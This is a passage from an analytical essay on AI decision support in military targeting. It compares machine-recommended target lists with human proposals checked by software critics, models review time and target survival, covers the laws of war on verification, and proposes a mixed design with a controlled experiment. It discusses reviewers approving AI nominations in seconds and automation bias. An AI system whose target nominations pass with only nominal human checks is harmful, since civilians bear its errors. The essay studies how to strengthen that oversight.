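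How long people spent on this is much less certain. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The figure comes from anonymous intelligence officers, who could describe their own work but could not give an average for the whole army.

At twenty seconds per person, reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours of work, which a team of 20 could finish in less than two working days. At half an hour per person, the same team would need nearly four months. Nobody has published how many people on the list the officers actually reviewed, but the calculation shows how much a list this long depends on quick approval.

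In September 2026, the army responded that trained people make the targeting decisions, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. This is consistent with the 20-second figure, because a trained officer can approve a target in 20 seconds. Records of how long reviews took and how often officers rejected targets would be more informative.

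Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further and argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Outsiders can't easily test either side's account. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed the public evidence on the Israeli and American systems and warned that, without privileged access, it is hard to tell what AI contributed to a particular use of force.

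### Time per target

Without reliable measurements, a simple model can at least show which parts of the work take the time. With a recommending aid, the time per target is *v*, the time a person takes to review a recommendation. With a critic, it is

*g* + *c* + *q·k*

where

- *g* is the time the person takes to work out a proposal
- *c* is the time the critic takes to run
- *q* is the chance that it raises an alert
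- *k* is the time it takes to resolve an alert.

As an illustration, suppose reviewing a recommendation takes 2 minutes and working out a proposal takes 20. The critic runs in half a minute, and 30 per cent of proposals set off an alert that takes 5 minutes to resolve. The average time per target with the critic is 20 + 0.5 + (0.3 × 5) = 22 minutes. One person could handle 30 targets an hour with the recommending aid but only about 2.7 with the critic.

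Nearly all of that difference comes from the person's own work. Someone working without an aid would take 20 minutes, so the critic adds only 2. If the same critic checked a recommended target after the two-minute review, the total would be 4 minutes.

Time measurements from medicine and aviation are mixed. AI Consult, the critic in the Kenyan clinics, made the typical visit about 23 per cent longer, though clinicians probably spent some of the extra time writing longer notes. In Pritchett's emergency-landing experiment, pilots were slowest with the planner that marked faults, but ready-made plans did not save them significant time compared with paper charts.

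Assuming a two-minute review also favours recommending, because it leaves little time to check the evidence. Suppose the 20 minutes of unaided work consist of 8 minutes searching for a target and 12 examining the evidence about it. A reviewer who examined the evidence as thoroughly would save only the 8 minutes of searching.

| Way of working | Minutes per target | Targets per person per hour |
|---|---|---|
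| Recommendation with a quick review | 2 | 30 |
| Recommendation with a full check of the evidence | 14 | 4.3 |
| Person's own proposal, then a critic | 22 | 2.7 |

The recommending aid is now about 1.6 times as fast as the critic, down from 11 times. The remaining gap depends on how long it takes to find a target. If analysts have to search hundreds of hours of video, recommending could be many times faster even with a full check. The check may also be less independent than it looks, since pilots in the flight-planning experiments examined the weather differently once they had seen the computer's route.

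Extra reviewing time isn't always useful. In the tutoring experiment, people spent several seconds longer on each item when GPT-4 explained its verdict, but they weren't significantly more accurate. A reviewer may learn more from spending 12 minutes looking at a recent photograph than reading the machine's reasons.

The least predictable part of the model is *k*. An analyst can dismiss an obvious false alarm in seconds, but an alert about old intelligence may require new images, which could take hours. An average hides this variation, since 29 alerts that take one minute each and one that takes two hours average about 5 minutes.

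### What more staff can and can't do

An organisation can handle more targets by hiring more people. To reach the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, it would need 34 people doing two-minute reviews or 367 people using the critic. The second team would be expensive, but much smaller than the 2003 targeting cell. Each target would also need attention from lawyers, planners and commanders, who may be harder to find than analysts.

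More staff could also have helped resolve warnings like those that commanders bypassed at the start of the Iran war. If 1,000 targets each had an alert about old intelligence, and each alert took half an hour to resolve, the work would take 500 staff hours, or ten hours for fifty people. That would have been a modest delay for targets chosen well before the war, although the checks would have taken longer if the staff had needed new images.

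Adding analysts reduces the delay on a target only up to a point. If ten targets arrived at once and each took 22 minutes, a single analyst would finish the last one after 220 minutes, while ten analysts would finish them all in 22. An eleventh analyst would make no difference unless two people could share the work on one target. For example, one could read the intelligence reports while the other studied the video, but they would then need time to compare what they had found.

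### Planned and fleeting targets

Whether a 22-minute delay matters depends on how long the target will stay where it is. Armed forces distinguish planned targets, such as bridges and headquarters, from dynamic ones. Interviewed in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described dynamic targets as those that are moving or that nobody selected in advance.

The delay hardly matters for planned targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, puts the usual timeline for planning a day's air sorties at 72 hours. The 22-minute delay is about half of one per cent of that.

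The number of planned targets is also manageable. American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day during the 38-day campaign. At 22 minutes each, preparing that many would take about 125 hours, or 16 people working eight-hour shifts. Quick reviews would need only two people. Working out a real target may take far longer than 20 minutes, but even at eight hours per target, about 340 people could keep up. That is few compared with Maven's 100,000 users, although most of them are presumably not qualified to propose targets.

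A fleeting target, such as a mobile missile launcher, may leave before the analyst has finished. If it is equally likely to leave in any given minute, the chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is

*P* = e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average time such targets stay in one place. The table applies this to the three ways of working. It leaves out the time needed to get approval and for the weapon to arrive.

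| Way of working | Minutes | Still there if targets stay 30 minutes on average | Still there if they stay 10 hours on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with a quick review | 2 | 94% | Over 99% |
| Recommendation with a full check of the evidence | 14 | 63% | 98% |
| Person's own proposal, then a critic | 22 | 48% | 96% |

With the shorter stay, critiquing would lose about half of the targets, and adding analysts would not prevent this once each target had one working on it. Some of those losses would be temporary, because a launcher that moves may show up again later, though it may fire before then.

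Troops under attack have even less time, but critiquing may delay them less than the table suggests. When soldiers on the ground ask for an air strike on a building, they have already made the proposal, so the 20 minutes of human work are over or were never needed. The critic adds only its running time and the time to resolve any alert. A comparison with the no-strike list, like the one that failed at Kunduz, can take a computer seconds. The danger is a false alarm that takes several minutes to clear while people are being shot at.

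The strongest recent example of speed protecting troops involves warning pilots of threats, not proposing targets. According to the Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat information to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot who responds to a false warning usually wastes some fuel, so it makes sense to send warnings immediately. A false target nomination can kill people uninvolved in the fighting, which makes a longer check easier to justify.

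### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of AI targeting argue that slow analysis has its own risks. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left much of their information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of that information might have revealed a threat, or shown that a building was full of civilians. A system that sorts through it quickly could make targeting more accurate if people use some of the time they save to check the results.

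There is little public evidence that faster targeting is also more careful. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths would not prove that Maven caused it, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time. But anyone who claims that faster targeting is more careful would need data on errors as well as speed.

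Militaries can easily use the saved time for more strikes instead. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that militaries were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, a lower rate of strikes would reduce military effectiveness less than the figures for targets per hour imply. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, adds that when an organisation measures success by the pace of targeting, people have less opportunity to question a recommendation.

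The law also limits how much checking a commander can skip. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, points out that those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Villar argues that approving a machine's target profile does not by itself meet this duty. What is feasible depends partly on the time available. A commander whose troops are under fire can't wait for new satellite images, but one planning to bomb a warehouse next week usually can.

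For many targets, the person's location may be known for only a few minutes, while the evidence that he is a fighter may have been on file for weeks. An analyst can examine that evidence, and have a critic test the conclusion, long before anyone knows where he is. Only the checks on his location and on who is with him have to be done quickly.

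## Which design suits target nomination

Nominating a target involves several tasks that don't all suit the same design. Analysts have to search large amounts of material, identify what they find, establish that attacking it would be lawful, and test the case for an attack before anyone acts on it. A program that finds trucks in hours of video may not help much in deciding whether one of those trucks is a lawful target.

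### Searching and identifying

A critic can check only what people propose, and people can't propose a target they have never seen. If a command's drones recorded 10,000 hours of video a day and 200 analysts each watched eight hours, the analysts would see 1,600 hours, or 16 per cent. A critic could improve the nominations from those hours, but it would have nothing to check from the other 8,400. Blanchard and Bruun similarly describe AI decision support as meant to spare analysts from interpreting more data than people can make sense of.

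Searching therefore suits a program that goes before the analysts, but its output determines what they look at, and they will rarely find out what it missed. Search software can also find reasons not to attack a target, although most discussion of it concerns finding targets. For example, video that no analyst has watched might show children arriving at a building every morning.

Identifying an object is different because the question often has a definite answer. A sharper image may settle whether the shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. In a panel discussion at a summit on military AI in The Hague, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales said that detecting objects was much easier for current systems than suggesting actions (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). He thought people would also have more chance to catch errors in detection.

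Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false leads, for the same reason that most drug alerts can be false. If 100 of 100,000 vehicles were launchers, a program that detected 95 per cent of the launchers and mistook 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers would mark 95 launchers and 999 other vehicles. Analysts would have about 1,100 vehicles to examine instead of 100,000, but fewer than one in ten of those would be a launcher, so a mark alone would be a very poor reason to nominate a vehicle.

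Analysts could record what they think each marked vehicle is before seeing the program's label, unless the program is clearly better than they are at telling vehicles apart.

### Establishing that a target is lawful

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though both accept a duty to take feasible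 precautions in attack.

A program that recognises objects can't settle these questions. A truck that carries rockets in the morning may carry flour in the afternoon, and it will look the same in photographs of both trips. On the Hague panel, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that an algorithm can supply only a technical proxy for a legal judgement. It may detect that a man is carrying a weapon, but this doesn't establish that attacking him at that moment would be lawful. He also warned that an algorithm could learn an unlawful practice, such as targeting men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area.

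An output such as "military objective, 87 per cent" would merge several kinds of doubt. It might be unclear what the building is, whether the enemy still uses it, or what an attack would achieve. A new image might settle the first question but not the last, which is for the commander to judge. The percentage would also be hard to test, because records of past strikes show which targets staff approved but often don't show whether those decisions were right.

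Software can still help with the legal question. It can display the evidence for each part of the test, with its date, and an analytical critic can flag a nomination that has no evidence of current military use. Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, made a similar distinction on the panel. He thought a system could calculate how safe or effective an action would be, but that a person should make the value judgements.

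| Task | Design that fits best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Program marks material first | Analysts never see what it misses |
| Identifying an object | Recommendation if the program is clearly more accurate, otherwise a second opinion | Most marks are false when targets are rare |
| Establishing lawful status | Person decides, with a display of the evidence and a critic that flags gaps | A technical proxy replaces the legal judgement |
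| Testing the case | Critic with separate data | Staff take a lack of objections as approval |

### Critics for military plans

Armed forces have experimented with software critics before, mostly for plans. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Southern California built one for US air campaigns. In *INSPECT*, Valente, Gil and Swartout recount offering a group of Air Force planners at the Pentagon six possible uses for the program. They expected the planners to choose ranking targets by priority, but the planners doubted that anyone could put the necessary knowledge into words, and chose consistency checking instead. The planners also ruled out checking plans against the rules of engagement, because the information was not readily available online, and against doctrine, which looked like a quagmire.

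Planners who used INSPECT entered a hierarchy of objectives, from gaining control of the air down to destroying particular facilities. A plan typically had hundreds or thousands of entries. The program flagged objectives that served no higher objective, tasks with conflicting timings, and missions with no suitable aircraft available. It graded each problem as a warning, caution or note, explained it and suggested a fix. The planners had expected it to catch novices' mistakes, but it found problems in every plan they had written themselves.

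This suggests that even experts' plans contained faults that a simple critic could find. But Valente and colleagues do not report how many of the problems were worth fixing, and they did not compare plans made with and without the program. *Research in Planning* lists demonstrations in 1996 and 1997 and another at a later Air Force exercise. *An Air Campaign Planning Evaluation Aid*, a page from the developers' research group, IKCAP, describes funding to move INSPECT into a planner intended for an Air Force command system, but does not show that INSPECT ever entered service.

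DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored several more critics in its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme (1997 to 1999). These critics assessed courses of action (outline plans for ground operations). *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base for Course of Action*, by Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, describes Disciple-COA, the critic from George Mason University. Disciple-COA checked plans against principles of war such as surprise and the concentration of force. In one plan, the main attack had a force ratio of 10.6 at the decisive point, compared with a recommended 3, and it listed this as a major strength.

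In July 1999, military experts scored four of these critics on how well they answered questions about sample plans. Disciple-COA did best, with 115 per cent for recall and 82 per cent for precision. Recall could exceed 100 per cent because the experts gave credit for good answers that were missing from their own list. Correctness made up only half of the basic score, and justification, clarity and sources made up the rest, so neither figure is the share of answers that were correct.

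The programme also tested whether officers could update a critic themselves, which would be useful because rules and enemies change between campaigns. Four officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, trained for about 16 hours, then spent around three hours teaching Disciple-COA to apply two of the principles. In *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*, Valente, Blythe and colleagues found that officers could also add checks to another critic, one of them after a 45-minute demonstration. Neither experiment tested whether officers made better plans with a critic's help. Tecuci and colleagues classed Disciple-COA as a research prototype.

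Canada's defence research agency took up the idea for its own planning process. *The Estimate Process* (Bélanger, 2006) describes the first phase of the project, in which researchers observed exercises and watched four officers plan for two scenarios. Irandoust wrote a survey of critics for the same project. In *Supporting Critical Thinking with Critiquing Systems in Military C2 Environments*, Irandoust and Boury-Brisset (2005) then proposed two kinds of critic but reported no trial of either. One would check plans against doctrine, and the other would retrieve lessons from similar past operations. They recommended using both in training, because planners under stress and time pressure were unlikely to examine their own reasoning.

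These projects are weak evidence that a critic would catch wrong targets. Irandoust says a critic can test whether the knowledge behind a solution is clear, coherent, workable and in agreement with reality. INSPECT and Disciple-COA mainly tested whether a plan was coherent and workable. A nomination can pass both tests and still name a school if someone has recorded the school as a naval base. The critic that retrieves past lessons might be more useful here. For example, if an analyst worked out a target's position from a street address, that critic could display the case of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

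### The duties to verify and take precautions

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations.

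Legally, the important step is the check after a target is proposed, whether a person or a program proposed it. A commander can verify, or fail to verify, a target from either source. If reviewers look only at evidence that the program selected, they may confirm its mistake without testing it. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a study of how the Israeli army reportedly uses such systems, Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight.

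A critic could also affect what counts as feasible. Once a command has software that can compare a target with recent public maps in seconds, it would be hard to justify skipping the comparison for a planned strike. Courts have not settled whether the duty should apply this way. The duty to suspend an attack is also a reason to keep the critic running after approval, because a building's use can change between the nomination and the strike.

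### The dispute over machine nominations

Supporters of recommending systems argue that trained reviewers with AI can be more precise than people working alone. The software reduces manual searching, which gives analysts more time to think. Blanchard and Bruun cite suggestions that it could also protect civilians by mapping critical infrastructure and improving collateral damage estimates. These systems should be compared with the people who do this work now, who get tired and rely on old records. AI did not nominate the targets when the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the Kunduz hospital were bombed.

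This is a serious argument, but it depends on how good the reviewers are. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Targeting staff have more training than students and may do better. Militaries could support their case by publishing how often reviewers catch planted errors.

*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024), published on the ICRC's blog, opposes any reliance on AI to identify and select targets. If enemy fighters misused one school bus, an AI system might come to treat every school bus as a target. It might also flag people for a trivial link to an enemy commander, such as having attended the same school.

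These objections could lead someone to confine machines to checking, although Viveros Álvarez does not propose this. The main attraction is that a false objection usually only delays a strike, while a false nomination can kill people. But delay can also kill people if the target is a launcher about to fire on a town. A critiquing system with poor data would also miss real faults. And without software to search it, much of the evidence that could clear a wrongly suspected person would go unexamined.

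Others doubt that either design secures human judgement. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on where one draws it. A driver using cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only supervises if it covers only speed. Similarly, a commander who approves a strike is in the loop for the strike, even if no one made an independent judgement when the target was added to the list. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control over AI in developing, selecting and engaging targets, with different ways of establishing that control at different stages.

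Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher on the Hague panel, was sceptical of that standard too. She argued that "control" assumes the person judges independently, but that the person's influence on a decision becomes impossible to separate from the machine's. Her argument applies to critics as well as recommending aids, because analysts who learn what a critic flags may write nominations to avoid its objections, as users of VDDE, a critic for telephone-menu design, began to do.

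The sceptics are right that neither design guarantees that people will exercise judgement. The choice still matters because it affects what they examine, as it did for the pilots in the Portland case. An analyst who has to write down why a building is a military objective must at least look for a reason.

### What government policies require

Some official policies require only that a person take part, while others also concern how people and machines work together.

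| Policy | What it covers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US rules of engagement, as officials described them in 2021 | Defence against small drones | A human in the loop |
| White House framework, 2024 | Decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons | A human in the loop |
| US directive on autonomy in weapons, 2023 version | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | An interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status |
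| Guiding principles from UN talks, 2019 | Autonomous weapons | Interaction between people and machines that ensures compliance with the law |
| Political declaration led by the United States, 2023 | Military AI in general | Training that helps people understand a system's limits and reduces automation bias |

The US weapons directive is the most specific about interfaces, but it applies to weapon systems and does not clearly cover intelligence software that proposes targets. DiNapoli identifies a regulatory gap for AI in target development. The UN principles do not specify the form of interaction, and the political declaration is not legally binding. None of the five policies determines whether the person or the computer should propose first.

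Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a separate international process for decision-support systems. They argue that measures to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard wrong outputs. A government could turn this into interface rules, such as requiring that rejecting a target takes no more clicks than accepting one, and that reviewers can open the original evidence and see its date. Inspectors could check compliance with such rules far more easily than with a promise of human judgement.

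### A mixed design

The task-by-task comparison suggests a way to combine the designs:

1. A program searches the data and marks possible evidence, without naming a target or giving a building or person a score.
2. An analyst examines the evidence and writes the nomination, including what the target is, why it is lawful and how recent each source is.
3. A critic searches separate data for evidence against the nomination and lists the sources that it searched.
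4. The analyst answers any objection in writing, and a serious one that remains goes to someone outside the team.
5. The critic repeats its search until the strike.

Suppose trucks arrive before dawn at a building on the edge of a town. A recommending aid might list the building as a probable rocket store, and a reviewer who opened the video would see trucks, which is consistent with that label. In the mixed design, the program marks the trucks and a military radio signal from the same street but doesn't label the building. The analyst concludes that it is a rocket store and writes down the reasons. The critic then finds a bakery at that address on a recent public map. A bakery would also receive deliveries before dawn, so the analyst needs an image that shows what the trucks are unloading.

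The critic should first receive only the location, because the analyst's reasoning could influence a language model. The critic can then compare its findings with the nomination.

The design could still fail at the first step, because five marks around one building come close to nominating it. They could narrow an analyst's thinking, as the suggested routes narrowed the pilots' thinking. It would help if the program also marked signs of civilian life. Analysts should also examine a random sample of unmarked material, which would show how much the program misses and keep them in the habit of searching.

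Writing the nomination protects judgement only if the analyst does the reasoning. A busy analyst might copy an old justification or have a language model draft one. The program would then effectively have made a nomination that is recorded under the analyst's name.

The critic's data may also be less independent than they look, since two maps can copy the same outdated source. An enemy could register a rocket store as a bakery to protect it, so a match on a public map should prompt another check rather than automatically cancel the nomination. In places that few people have mapped, the critic may miss a clinic or school because nobody recorded it.

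A wide search for contrary evidence will also produce many false objections. If the critic searches 50 independent sources, and each has a 2 per cent chance of producing a misleading objection to a sound nomination, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Analysts would soon learn to dismiss the critic's objections, so it needs a threshold for reporting them.

### An experiment to test it

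No published trial appears to have compared these designs for nominating targets. Researchers could randomly assign trained analysts to five groups and give every group the same video, reports and working hours.

| Group | Help provided |
|---|---|
| No aid | Ordinary search tools |
| Recommending aid | A ranked list of proposed targets |
| Critic only | Objections to the analyst's own nominations |
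| Mixed, shared data | Marked evidence, then a critic that uses the same records |
| Mixed, separate data | Marked evidence, then a critic that uses other sources |

The material would include real military sites from old cases or exercises, and misleading ones such as the bakery or a base that has become a school. The main measure would be the share of misleading sites that analysts nominated. A group that nominated very few sites would do well on this measure, so researchers would also need to count the real targets each group missed. Comparing the two mixed groups would show how much the separate data contributed. Comparing the recommending and critic-only groups would test the two designs directly, which researchers have seldom done.

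In several of the earlier experiments, people got about half or more of the items wrong when the machine's output was misleading. To detect a fall in this error rate from 50 to 40 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of success and the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need about 385 decisions on misleading sites. Decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar, and if each analyst saw 20 misleading sites, a correlation of 0.05 between those decisions would nearly double the number needed. Each group would then need about 38 analysts, for a total of 190.

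If a fifth of the sites were misleading, each analyst would have to examine 100 sites. This would take about a week at 22 minutes per site, the time used earlier for a person to make a proposal and then have a critic respond. A lower share of misleading sites would be more realistic, since people become suspicious when they meet them often, but the experiment would take longer. Half of the sites should have a tight deadline, to test each design under pressure like that reported before the Minab strike.
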